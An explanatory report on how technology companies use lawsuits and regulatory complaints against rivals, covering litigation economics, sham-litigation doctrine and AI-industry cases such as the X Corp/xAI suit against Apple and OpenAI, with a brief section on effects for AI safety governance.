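# How technology companies use lawsuits and regulatory complaints against their rivals, and what this does to AI safety governance

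## How can a company use the law against a rival?

Technology companies often sue their competitors or ask a regulator to investigate them. In August 2025, for example, two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X Corp and the AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), sued Apple and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They accused the defendants of a scheme to dominate the AI market and sought billions of dollars in damages (Curriden 2025, *Elon Musk Hires Carrington Coleman and NY Firm to Battle Apple, OpenAI*). Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and OpenAI faces a jury in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*).

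A rival-initiated legal action is a lawsuit or regulatory complaint that a competitor of the target brings or pays for. Some expose real wrongdoing, some mainly burden the target, and many do both. A company can sue under competition law, sue over copyright, patents or trade secrets, complain to a competition authority, write to a state attorney general, or get someone else to complain. The choice determines who pays, who can drop the case, and whether the company that started it can collect any money.

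### Taking the rival to court

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids companies to agree among themselves to restrain trade, and forbids any one company to win or keep a monopoly by shutting others out. A private antitrust suit is a case that a company or person, rather than the government, brings under these rules. In the United States, a successful plaintiff can recover an unusually large sum. *Suits by persons injured* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, lets anyone whose business or property is harmed by a violation sue in federal court and recover three times the loss, known as treble damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee.

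The plaintiff pays its own lawyers until it wins, but if it loses, it does not normally have to pay the defendant's. It also chooses whom to sue, what to ask for and when to stop. X Corp and SpaceXAI could drop Apple from their suit and keep OpenAI in it without explaining why in their filing, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) noted.

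Much of the pressure on a defendant comes well before any verdict. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath during a stage called discovery. McAfee and Vakkur (2004) point out in *The Strategic Abuse of the Antitrust Laws* that much of the conduct at issue in antitrust is illegal only if the company has no good competitive reason for it. The defendant therefore has to explain and document its behavior, sometimes with tens of millions of pages, while its executives spend days or even weeks testifying and preparing to testify. McAfee and Vakkur conclude that defending such a case can cost much more than bringing it, though the threat of a countersuit narrows the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, because they rely on cases they picked rather than a count of costs across many suits, and lawyers had asked McAfee for expert opinions in three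 of those cases. But the burden can clearly be enormous. When Walmart sued Visa and Mastercard (as a customer, not a competitor), lawyers questioned witnesses under oath more than 430 times and the parties produced five million pages before a trial.

Discovery also exposes the plaintiff's files, and judges limit it to material relevant to the case. The Texas court refused to let OpenAI see Apple's settlement with SpaceXAI because it found the document irrelevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

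The time a case takes varies widely. AOL sued Microsoft in January 2002, soon after the government settled its own case against Microsoft, and settled for $750 million sixteen months later. Walmart's suit was eight years old and still awaiting trial when McAfee and Vakkur wrote about it. If the March date holds, the case against OpenAI will have taken about a year and a half to reach a jury.

A company can also sue over something it owns. Copyright protects code and text against copying, patents protect inventions, and trade-secret law protects confidential know-how against people who obtain it improperly. The plaintiff pays for and controls the case much as in an antitrust suit, but it only has to show that the rival took or used what belonged to it, not that competition was harmed. It can win compensation, sometimes the rival's profits, and a court order against the product. Judges may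 increase patent and trade-secret awards when the defendant acted willfully, but these awards are not tripled automatically as antitrust damages are.

The loser of a trade-secret suit sometimes has to pay the winner's lawyers too. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached its engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information with them. By June 2026 a federal judge had dismissed the case twice, the second time for good, ruling that the complaint at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the federal trade-secrets statute does not prohibit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reported that xAI planned to appeal and that OpenAI had asked the judge to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs. A trade-secret case can therefore end in the trial court within about a year, whereas Oracle's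 copyright suit against Google, which went through the appeals court twice and on to the Supreme Court, ran from 2010 to 2021.

A company that sues a rival also risks being sued in return. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that current and former employees had helped OpenAI steal hardware secrets while it was building a competitor to the iPhone, according to Constantin's *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (2026). *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that the defendants agreed to a forensic inspection, in which specialists typically search computers and files for traces of copying. OpenAI has since accused one of its own former workers of taking confidential files to Apple, and asked the judge for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential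 Files To Apple*. McAfee and Vakkur explain that a counterclaim lets the defendant demand the other side's documents and gives both sides something to trade in a settlement. It can also badly hurt the company that sued first. When the patent owner Hazeltine sued the television maker Zenith for infringement in 1959, Zenith answered with an antitrust claim, and a trial court awarded it nearly $35 million in treble damages.

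A remedy is what a court or regulator orders a losing company to pay, stop or change. Damages are one kind, and another is an injunction, a court's order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction before the trial if the plaintiff looks likely to win and would meanwhile suffer harm that money could not repair. For a company that sells a fast-changing product, such an order may be worth more than damages awarded years later. The printer maker Lexmark obtained a preliminary injunction that barred Static Control Components from making chips for replacement toner cartridges, and Static Control filed an antitrust suit against Lexmark the same day. Judges often refuse requests for preliminary injunctions. When Musk asked a court to pause OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a more conventional company, the judge declined but brought the trial forward, according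 to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025).

Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to block a merger, and the delay alone may be enough to stop the deal. McAfee and Vakkur describe a funeral company that dropped a hostile bid for its largest competitor barely three months after announcing it, once the competitor had won the chance to pursue an antitrust suit in New York.

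### Asking an authority to act

A company can act as a complainant by asking a regulator to investigate a rival and supplying evidence. It pays for the lawyers and economists who prepare the complaint, and taxpayers fund the rest. The regulator controls the case, and may shelve the complaint, widen it into a different case, or settle on terms the complainant dislikes. Any fine goes to public funds, so the complainant stands to gain from a change in its rival's conduct.

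A company may also gain evidence from a government case against its rival. McAfee and Vakkur observe that many private plaintiffs often sue after a government victory. They give the example of Hanover Shoe, which sued the dominant maker of shoe machinery and used the findings from the government's earlier case as its primary evidence. A company can thus let an authority prove the violation and then sue for treble damages itself.

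The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, enforces EU competition law. The Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* describes the two regulations that have set the procedure since May 2004. If the Commission declines to pursue a formal complaint, it must explain why in a decision that the complainant can challenge in the EU's courts, a right that American complainants lack. A successful complaint can lead to a fine of up to a tenth of the target's worldwide turnover and an order to change its practices. A complainant that wants compensation has to sue separately in a national court, where damages are not tripled. Investigations that end in a fine usually take several years, and appeals add more.

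People disagree about whether the right to a formal answer makes complaining too easy. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American advocacy group, argues that filing costs a rival next to nothing while the Commission must spend scarce staff time on a detailed reply, which tempts rivals to exploit the system. The Commission's own officials have complained about the workload. Brook, Cseres and Van Rompuy report in *Balancing Technical Expertise and Efficiency with Democratic Accountability* that in June 2023 Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's most senior competition official, called the system "unsatisfactory for everyone" and said the Commission was thinking of abolishing formal complaints. He also conceded that complainants mostly "don't get any answer in the end anyway," which suggests that complaints are a fairly weak weapon. A complaint that the Commission shelves burdens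 the target fairly little, whereas an American lawsuit that survives its first months puts the defendant through discovery whatever the result. The law firm Paul Weiss (2025) reported that the Commission began consulting on a revision of the rules in July 2025, and that one option was to drop the formal rejection decision. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), member states would agree on a new text in 2027 at the earliest.

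The United States has two national competition authorities, the Federal Trade Commission and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department. Any company may complain to either, and neither has to open a case or explain why it has not. If an agency acts, it can ask for orders that stop a practice, block a merger or break up a company, and the Justice Department can also prosecute some violations as crimes. A contested case commonly takes years from the first inquiry to the final appeal.

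A letter to a state attorney general costs the least. Every American state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, whom voters elect in most states. The office can enforce state consumer and charity law as well as federal antitrust law. Federal law lets an attorney general sue for treble damages on behalf of the state's residents, but the court must exclude any money that belongs to a business entity, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing service. A rival therefore cannot collect damages this way. It can hope only for a court order, a penalty or a negotiated promise that constrains its competitor. A negotiated promise may come within months, but a contested suit is no quicker than a federal one.

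### Getting somebody else to complain

A company can also stay in the background and pay or persuade others to object. It bears the cost, or part of it, and loses some control, because the person who signs the complaint can settle or lose interest. What can be won, and how soon, depends on whether that person sues or writes to a regulator. When the software company Oracle made a hostile bid for PeopleSoft in 2003, PeopleSoft urged its own customers to make their views known to the Justice Department, which is more likely to look hard at a merger when customers object. The oil refiner Holly tried to stop a competing pipeline in Texas partly by inducing farmers along the route to sue. Its target, Longhorn Partners, answered with a $1 billion antitrust suit, and Holly eventually agreed to pay $25 million and to ship fuel through the very pipeline it had opposed. (This is one of the cases in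 which McAfee gave an expert opinion.)

Campaigns aimed at lawmakers carry less legal risk. American railroads once hired a public relations firm to turn legislators against the trucking industry, using paid actors who posed as ordinary citizens. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate antitrust law. But a regulator or newspaper reader may see a complaint from a farmer or customer and never learn who is behind it.

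### Merit, motive and effect

Three questions help to judge any of these actions: whether the claim had merit, what the company that brought it wanted, and how the action affected the industry and the public. People tend to confuse these questions, and assume that a self-interested complaint is baseless or that a lost case did no harm.

McAfee and Vakkur show, partly without meaning to, that a company can sue for selfish reasons and still be right about the violation. They list seven purposes of private antitrust suits that have nothing to do with promoting competition, among them extracting money, changing the terms of a contract and keeping a new competitor out. They grant that real violations sometimes lie behind such suits and that a plaintiff's motives generally do not count as evidence. They classify the independent repair companies' suit against Kodak for withholding spare parts as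 an attempt to stop a successful firm from competing vigorously, but the Supreme Court sided with the repair companies. A rival is often the first to notice a violation because it loses the sales, and it has the records and money to prove one.

A lawsuit's effects don't always depend on its merit. A local newspaper sued a group of real estate brokers who had started their own advertising magazine. The brokers won but paid more than $1.2 million in legal fees. OpenAI spent a similar sum on a trade-secret suit that a judge threw out. A company in that position may well become more careful about what it asks new hires about their old jobs, which could be good or bad for everyone else. A plaintiff can also win money without changing the practice it sued over. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit over OpenAI's restructuring (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against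 OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't show whether the litigation changed how OpenAI restructured.

Settlements make it even harder to judge whether a claim had merit. Because Apple and SpaceXAI kept the terms of their settlement secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple paid to end a strong claim or SpaceXAI dropped a weak one.

### AI safety governance

AI safety governance means the laws, company commitments, outside checks and agreements meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, whose enforcement is still taking shape. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a draft procedure under which certain investigative steps would each restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a ten-year limit.

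Legal fights between AI companies could affect AI safety governance in several ways. Discovery may bring out internal safety documents that no regulator has asked for. Safety rules give companies new grounds for complaints against one another, whether or not anyone is in danger. Agreements between competitors to hold back are also suspect under antitrust law, even when the companies say they are doing it for safety. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" and slow AI development together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Those plaintiffs are customers, but a rival could bring the same kind of claim if it had lost business because of a safety agreement.

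## Why would a company sue or complain when it could simply compete?

A company that is losing customers to a rival can cut its prices, improve its product or advertise more. It can also sue the rival or complain to a regulator. In his 1990 critique *Private Antitrust Enforcement*, the economist Shughart treats all of these as competing investments and expects the company to pick the one likely to bring the best return.

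*Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* (Baumol and Ordover, 1985) is the best-known statement of the worry that companies can use laws meant to protect competition to escape it. Shughart explains that a law against mergers that create monopolies also lets a company attack a merger that would only make two rivals more efficient, and a law against certain price cuts lets it attack a rival whose prices are low because its costs are low. He quotes Baumol and Ordover's view that treble damages give companies "a direct incentive for protectionist activity."

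Shughart goes further and suggests that when a competitor objects to something, this is itself evidence that consumers would benefit. In 1983 General Motors and Toyota planned to build a small car together in California, and Chrysler and Ford asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop them. If the venture had been a way to raise prices, Shughart argues, Chrysler and Ford should have kept quiet, because they could have raised their own prices too or picked up the customers who left. They had reason to complain only if the new car would be cheaper or better. The FTC approved the venture but limited it to 250,000 cars a year.

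A competitor that objects to a merger expects to lose money, but it could lose money from either a good merger or a bad one. Krattenmaker and Salop point out in *Exclusion and Antitrust* that a merged company may hurt a rival by persuading suppliers or distributors to treat the rival worse, and consumers then lose as well.

### Seven uses, and a disputed example

The seven purposes on McAfee and Vakkur's list, which they drew from American cases, are:

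1. Getting money out of a successful rival. The tobacco company Conwood won $1.05 billion from its larger competitor U.S. Tobacco, whose employees it accused of removing its display racks from shops.
2. Changing the terms of a contract. The owner of one ski mountain in Aspen sued the owner of the other three, which had stopped selling a joint ticket, and won treble damages.
3. Punishing a company that breaks an informal understanding among competitors. A price war would hurt everyone, whereas a lawsuit hurts mainly its target. McAfee and Vakkur admit that their examples here are speculative.
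4. Answering a lawsuit. BMC Software demanded more than $200 million from several firms for taking trade secrets, met an antitrust claim in reply, and ended up paying $30 million.
5. Fending off a hostile takeover by threatening delay, as in the funeral-company case.
6. Keeping a new competitor out. A bakery in Utah sued three national companies that were selling cheap pies in its area, and the Supreme Court sided with the bakery.
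7. Stopping a successful firm from competing hard. The cigarette maker Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to hurt it, but lost in the Supreme Court.

As in the Kodak suit, a plaintiff on this list may be right. For example, a jury and an appeals court agreed that U.S. Tobacco had broken the law.

McAfee and Vakkur's opening example, which needs even more caution, is Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker. Digital had designed the fastest processor of its day, the Alpha, but used Intel's slower Pentium chips in many of its own machines. In their account, Digital threatened Intel with antitrust action in 1997, when the FTC was already looking into Intel, and Intel had little choice but to settle. Digital received $700 million, discounts and continued access to Pentium chips, and it slowed Intel's move into faster processors.

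According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Digital Equipment Corporation* (1998), Digital sued Intel in May 1997, alleging that Pentium chips infringed ten Digital patents. Intel sued back two weeks later over confidential technical information, then accused Digital of infringing fifteen Intel patents. The companies settled in October. Digital's executives publicly called Intel a monopolist, so antitrust was part of the pressure, but none of the three lawsuits the FTC lists was an antitrust case.

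The $700 million also paid for Digital's chip-making operations, including a modern factory in Massachusetts (Intel, 1997). The two companies licensed their patents to each other for ten years, and Digital promised to build computers around Intel's next family of processors. Gwennap (1997) reported that Intel would pay a smaller sum for the patent license and reportedly improve Digital's discounts. *Intel and Digital end patent dispute*, in The Irish Times, quoted one person close to the talks as saying the whole package was worth more than $1.5 billion to Digital. The sale itself closed at about $625 million, according to Tech Monitor. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this Intel paid for the factory and how much it paid to end the lawsuit.

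The settlement probably didn't slow Intel down either. The FTC feared it would help Intel, because Intel was Digital's strongest competitor and would now be manufacturing the Alpha. The FTC let the deal through only after Digital agreed to conditions that included licensing the Alpha to AMD and Samsung.

Suing was also dangerous for Digital. Microprocessor Report (1998) noted that Intel had cut off Digital's access to technical information and prototype chips after the lawsuit, which could have stopped Digital from developing viable Intel-based computers. Those computers brought in more than $2.2 billion a year. The FTC charged Intel with abusing its monopoly power against Digital and two other patent holders. A 1999 order, summarized in the FTC's *In the Matter of Intel Corporation*, forbids Intel to withhold certain technical information to obtain patent licenses. Digital sued for its own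 reasons, but its lawsuit helped expose conduct that the government thought illegal.

### When does a lawsuit pay?

A simple rule captures the choice. A company that cares only about money should sue if

p × 3D + S + B > c

- p is the chance that the case goes all the way to a verdict and the company wins.
- D is the loss it can prove. American antitrust law triples it, hence 3D.
- S is the expected settlement: what the defendant would pay to end the case, multiplied by the chance that it does so.
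- B is the gain from having a distracted or more cautious rival, whatever the court decides.
- c is what the lawsuit costs the plaintiff.

Suppose a company can prove a loss of $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of winning at trial. If damages are tripled, the expected award is $3 million. A 30 percent chance of a $5 million settlement adds $1.5 million. If the rival also spends a year preparing witnesses instead of products, that delay is worth another $4 million to the company, for a total of $8.5 million. A suit that costs $6 million is therefore worth filing, but without the benefit from the delay it would lose money on average.

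If the claim is hopeless, p and S are both zero and the rule reduces to B > c. If the lawsuit makes the rival postpone a product, and the delay is worth $8 million to the plaintiff, the plaintiff still gains $2 million after costs from a case it is certain to lose.

B can also be negative, as Digital found when Intel retaliated. A countersuit has the same effect, as does a judge dismissing the case before the rival has had to do much. The cost c depends on who pays the lawyers. In a country where the loser pays, the plaintiff in the hopeless case would also owe the defendant's legal bill, and if that came to $10 million, the plaintiff would lose $8 million on the suit. But Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that a defendant can recover only its direct legal costs, which may be a fairly small part of the burden. It typically cannot recover the cost of its executives'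 time.

Shughart estimated what each side could expect from a lawsuit, using data that the economists Steven Salop and Lawrence White had collected on more than 2,350 private antitrust cases filed between 1973 and 1983. Plaintiffs won 28 percent of the cases that reached a final judgment, and the average award was $456,000. Shughart assumed that each side spent a fifth of that sum on lawyers and that a losing defendant paid for both. The average plaintiff could expect to gain about $62,000 from a trial, and the average defendant could expect to lose $244,400. Any settlement between those two figures would leave both sides better off than a trial would, and 73 percent of the cases settled before trial.

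He thinks that gap leaves room for nuisance suits. The gap would exist for well-founded claims too, since it comes mostly from the legal costs both sides save by settling. And because few cases reach a judgment, their results may be a poor guide to what the others were worth. His figures do support the idea that a claim is an asset with a price. When an investor bought the market-research firm Information Resources in 2003, the deal entitled shareholders to 60 percent of whatever the firm's antitrust suit against ACNielsen brought in.

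### Raising rivals' costs

Raising rivals' costs means profiting by making a competitor's business more expensive, without improving your own. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with the better-known tactic of predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing is expensive and pays off only later, if at all. A company that raises a rival's costs does not have to drive the rival out or lose money first, because the rival cuts its output as soon as its costs go up, and prices rise at once.

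Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones, but two firms are enough to show the effect. Firms A and B sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce, taking the other's output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units sold. Each firm's cost per unit is 40. A maximizes its profit by subtracting B's output from 60 and producing half of the remainder. B does the same with A's output, so they settle at 20 units each. Then B's cost per unit rises to 46.

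| | Both costs 40 | B's cost rises to 46 |
|---|---|---|
| A's output | 20 | 22 |
| B's output | 20 | 16 |
| Price | 60 | 62 |
| A's profit | 400 | 484 |
| B's profit | 400 | 256 |

A earns 84 more without improving anything, while B earns 144 less and customers pay more for fewer units. A would still gain if the change also raised its own unit cost, as long as that increase was less than 3. Salop and Scheffman similarly find that, for their dominant firm to gain, the price it can charge for its existing output has to rise by more than its average cost.

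A lawsuit can produce the extra 6 in several ways. A court may order B to pay a license fee on every unit, or B may have to switch to a more expensive design. The effect on A is the same if B has to remove a feature and buyers will then pay 6 less for its product. If the license fee goes to A, A collects another 96 (6 on each of B's 16 units) and its profit reaches 580.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not B deserves to pay. If B copied A's invention, the fee is fair and B's old cost of 40 was artificially low. A higher cost for one competitor also doesn't always hurt customers, because with enough other competitors the price would barely move. Krattenmaker and Salop therefore ask first whether the conduct raised rivals' costs and then whether it gave the company power over prices.

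Suppose instead that the lawsuit costs B a one-off 100 in legal fees. B's profit falls to 300, but each additional unit still costs it 40, so it goes on producing 20 units at a price of 60. A gains nothing and has its own lawyers to pay. In this model, a company cannot profit from a rival's one-off legal bills alone unless they are so large that the rival leaves the market.

Hviid and Olczak study that exception, and they give lawsuits brought mainly to harm the defendant as one example. If B quit, A would be alone in the market, charge 70 and earn 900. If a legal fight costs each firm slightly more than 400, which is all the profit B makes, B is better off leaving. A then keeps almost 500 after its legal costs, compared with 400 before. So the tactic can be profitable even when it costs the attacker as much as the target. It works only if B can avoid the legal costs by leaving, and a defendant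 facing damages for things it has already done can't always do that. Legal costs must also be about as large as the target's entire profit, so the tactic mostly threatens small firms and companies still deciding whether to enter the market.

### Complaining instead

Complaining to a regulator instead of suing changes nearly every term in the rule. The complainant gives up control of the case, treble damages (3D) and usually a settlement (S), because it has no claim of its own to settle. In return, its cost (c) falls to that of preparing a thorough complaint.

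The remaining reason to complain is the chance of a useful order. Suppose a complaint costs $300,000 and has a 5 percent chance of changing the rival's conduct in a way worth $20 million to the complainant. The complaint is worth $1 million on average, so filing it makes sense even though it will probably fail. Krattenmaker and Salop say that, apart from one famous case, the clearest examples of pure exclusion mainly involve companies misusing government processes, for instance by petitioning an agency to keep a competitor out. Chrysler and Ford failed to stop the General Motors and Toyota venture, but they still got a limit on its production.

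An American complainant that hopes to sue for damages loses little by waiting for the government to sue first, because the usual four-year time limit for a private antitrust suit is paused during a government antitrust suit. According to Shughart, about two-thirds of private antitrust suits between 1946 and 1963 followed a successful Justice Department prosecution of the same defendants.

### Why let rivals sue at all?

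The main argument for private suits is that a rival often notices a violation first and can afford to prove it. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2008), in *Private v. public antitrust enforcement*, point out that agencies watch many industries, while a competitor encounters the conduct in its daily business and understands the costs and practices behind it. *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, 2026) codes all 474 Supreme Court antitrust decisions over 130 years and argues that American antitrust cannot have a lasting revival without private litigation. Shughart's finding that two-thirds of private suits followed a government prosecution weakens the claim that private plaintiffs find violations first, at least for the years it covers, although the other third did not follow one.

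Economists have debated since the 1970s whether private parties or governments should enforce the law, and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston surveyed the debate in 2006. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that private enforcers competing for fines could deter wrongdoing as well as a government could. William Landes and Richard Posner replied that higher fines let a government save money by catching fewer offenders, but make private enforcers sue more, which may deter too much. Mitchell Polinsky worried that private enforcers would deter too little because they would neglect offenders too poor to pay. McAfee and colleagues observe that these arguments generally assume private enforcers pursue only the guilty.

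McAfee and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, firm 1 can do something that takes profit T from firm 2. The action is either illegal or good for consumers. Firm 2 knows which, but the government has only an imperfect signal. If someone sues, the court reaches the right verdict with probability r. A guilty verdict makes firm 1 undo the action and pay T to firm 2. Firm 2 therefore expects to recover r × T by suing over an illegal action and (1 − r) × T by suing over a legal one.

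Suppose T is 100 and firm 2 must spend 20 to sue. If the court is right 90 percent of the time, a justified suit is worth 90 and an unjustified one 10, so firm 2 sues only when firm 1 has broken the law. Firm 1 can foresee this, so it stays within the law and improves its business without fear of being sued. If the court is right only 60 percent of the time, a justified suit is worth 60 and an unjustified one 40, so firm 2 sues in either case. Firm 1 then has to defend itself whenever it does something good for consumers, and if its defense costs more than 60, it gives up on the improvement.

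In this model, private suits therefore help when courts are accurate enough. When courts are less accurate, private suits help only if the government litigates expensively and is often misinformed. Relying on private suits alone is never best, because some victims cannot afford to sue.

Treble damages change the result. In the example, tripling makes an unjustified suit in the 90 percent court worth 30, more than the 20 it costs. Sidak (2026), in *Antitrust Treble Damages and Economic Efficiency*, explains that only the first third compensates the victim, and the rest is supposed to deter violations and encourage people to sue. McAfee and colleagues suggest separating what the defendant pays from what the plaintiff receives. If firm 1 paid 300 but firm 2 received only 100, with the rest going to the public, firm 2 would again sue only over real violations.

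They also propose charging a fee for complaints. Complaining is free in their model, so firm 2 would complain whether or not the conduct was legal, and the government learns nothing from the complaint. With the court that is right 60 percent of the time, a government case is worth 60 to a company if the violation is real and 40 if the conduct is legal, so the company would pay a fee of 50 only when the violation is real. The fee works only if companies cannot sue on their own and the government cannot act unless somebody pays, and neither condition holds in the United States.

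The model leaves out settlements and gives firm 2 no benefit from distracting firm 1, so S and B are both zero. Setting B to zero matters a great deal, because a plaintiff whose B exceeds its c will sue however accurate the court is. The model also fits some violations badly. Competitors outside a price-fixing cartel often profit from the higher prices and have little reason to report it, and a company that an illegal scheme has already destroyed may no longer exist to sue.

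*Private Antitrust Litigation* (2005), an earlier paper by the same economists, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, examines which rivals deserve the most suspicion. It compares a company's loss when a competitor becomes more efficient with its loss when a competitor unfairly raises the company's costs. In the two-firm example above, B lost 144 when its own cost rose by 6. If A had instead cut its own cost by 6, B would have lost only 76. B has more to gain from stopping the unfair act, but a loss of 76 is still a reason to sue over the fair one.

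With more firms, an unfair act that burdens all of A's competitors at once does less damage to each of them. If demand is a straight line, as in the example, a company loses as much from a competitor's efficiency as from its unfair act when there are three firms, and more from the efficiency when there are four or more. For other shapes of demand, the plaintiff's size matters too, and the three economists conclude that in a concentrated industry a small firm's suit against a dominant one is more suspect than the reverse. But they compare only how much each kind of conduct hurts, and don't estimate how often dominant firms break the law. If dominant firms break it often, many of the small firms suing them will be right.

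## What filters out baseless cases, and how well does it work?

A judge cannot tell from an antitrust complaint alone whether the plaintiff has a real grievance or only wants to harm a competitor. American courts have developed several rules to deal with this. Some determine when filing a lawsuit is itself illegal. Others let judges end weak cases before trial, sometimes before the defendant has spent much on discovery.

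### When is it illegal to sue?

A company rarely breaks antitrust law by asking the government for help, even if it hopes to ruin a competitor. The U.S. Supreme Court established this protection, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, in two cases. *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) concerned the railroads' publicity campaign against truckers, and *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) added that the purpose of such a campaign makes no difference. The Court gave two reasons for the protection, which it repeated in *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972). The first is that elected governments need to hear what people want, and Congress passed the antitrust laws to regulate business, not politics. The second is that the First Amendment guarantees a right to petition the government.

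The 1972 case extended the protection to companies that go to agencies and courts, because these are parts of the government too. It also showed where the protection ends. Trucking companies in California needed official permission to operate, and a group of them had allegedly agreed to oppose nearly every application their competitors made, with or without grounds. According to the complaint, the members paid into a joint fund each month in proportion to their income and made sure their competitors knew about the program. A small company that expected a well-funded fight over every application might well stop applying.

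The justices called this a sham, meaning that the group was using the legal process itself to hurt competitors instead of seeking a particular decision. Sham litigation is a baseless case brought to hurt a competitor in this way, whatever the result. The justices reasoned that one baseless claim may go unnoticed, but a pattern of them can show abuse. They were ruling only on whether the case could go to trial, so the decision does not establish that the group had done any of this. A company that misleads a court also cannot rely on the same protection as one that misleads the public in a political campaign, and a company that uses a fraudulently obtained patent against a competitor may violate antitrust law.

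That left open how to treat a single lawsuit that a company files without caring whether it wins, and lower courts disagreed about this for two decades. The federal appeals court in Chicago withdrew protection when the stakes, multiplied by the chance of winning, were less than the cost of the suit. In the rule for when a lawsuit pays, this means leaving out B, the benefit of a distracted rival, and checking whether the rest of the sum still covers the cost, c.

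The Supreme Court rejected that approach in a dispute over hotel movies. A resort in Palm Springs, California, rented videodiscs to its guests and hoped to sell disc players to other hotels. Columbia Pictures and seven other studios, which licensed films to hotels through a cable system, sued the resort for copyright infringement in 1983. The studios lost because the courts decided that a hotel room is not a public place, so playing a disc there was not a public performance. The resort had countersued under antitrust law, arguing that the studios had never honestly believed in their case.

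The U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1993) sets out a test with two steps:

1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, so that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it.
2. Only if the lawsuit is baseless may the judge look at motive, and ask whether the plaintiff was trying to hurt a competitor through the process of litigation instead of its outcome.

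The resort failed at the first step because appeals courts in other parts of the country had interpreted "public" more broadly, and the studios might have won there. That gave the studios probable cause, which requires only a reasonable belief that there is a chance of winning. The justices also held that the resort had no right to the documents it had requested about the studios' reasons for suing. It did not matter whether the studios cared about winning, whether the damages could have repaid their costs, or whether they had sued mainly to harm the resort through the litigation itself.

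Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the test too broad. He described a plaintiff with some hope of winning, but at such enormous cost that it would sue only because the process harms its competitor. He would have left room for courts to call such a suit a sham. But he also wrote that courts may "presume that every litigant intends harm to his adversary," which is the best argument for ignoring motive in ordinary cases.

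Proving that a lawsuit was a sham removes the plaintiff's protection from antitrust liability, but the target must still prove the rest of an antitrust violation, such as an attempt to monopolize a market. A judge can separately punish lawyers and their clients for frivolous filings, and the victim of a malicious and groundless suit can sometimes sue for wrongful civil proceedings. But probable cause for the original suit is a complete defense to that claim too.

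### How judges end weak cases early

Most defendants want to end the case cheaply more than they want to punish the plaintiff. Their first chance to do so is a motion to dismiss, which a judge usually decides on the complaint alone, assuming that the facts it alleges are true.

Judges became much more willing to grant these motions after a 2007 Supreme Court case. Telephone customers had accused the large regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories and hold back new competitors. The customers could show that the companies had behaved alike, but companies may do so without any agreement. According to Foley's *Supreme Court Raises the Pleading Bar on Sherman Act Section 1 Claims* (2007), the justices held that a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible and not merely conceivable.

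Their reason was the cost of discovery. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* notes that the plaintiffs claimed to represent at least 90 percent of subscribers to local telephone or high-speed internet service, so searching the companies' files would have been a vast task. CCBJ's *Supreme Court's Twombly Decision Should Benefit Defendants In Many Commercial Cases* quotes Justice Souter's warning that the expense would push defendants to "settle even anemic cases." Competition Policy International explained that in 2009 the court confirmed in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* that the same standard applies to every civil case in federal court, including those that companies bring there over copyright or trade secrets.

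The standard is hard on some honest plaintiffs, because the evidence of a secret agreement is usually in the defendants' files, which a plaintiff cannot see until discovery. It is less of a problem for a company complaining about things its competitor did openly, such as signing exclusive contracts or cutting prices.

A competitor must also show antitrust injury, which is harm that comes from reduced competition rather than from tougher competition. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977). Brunswick, one of the two largest makers of bowling equipment, had been taking over bowling centers since 1965. Three competing centers sued for three times the profits they had missed. They argued that the centers Brunswick bought would otherwise have closed, and that the plaintiffs would then have gained the customers. The Court refused because, even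 if the takeovers were illegal, the plaintiffs were asking for compensation for having to compete. It required them to prove harm "of the type that the antitrust laws were intended to prevent."

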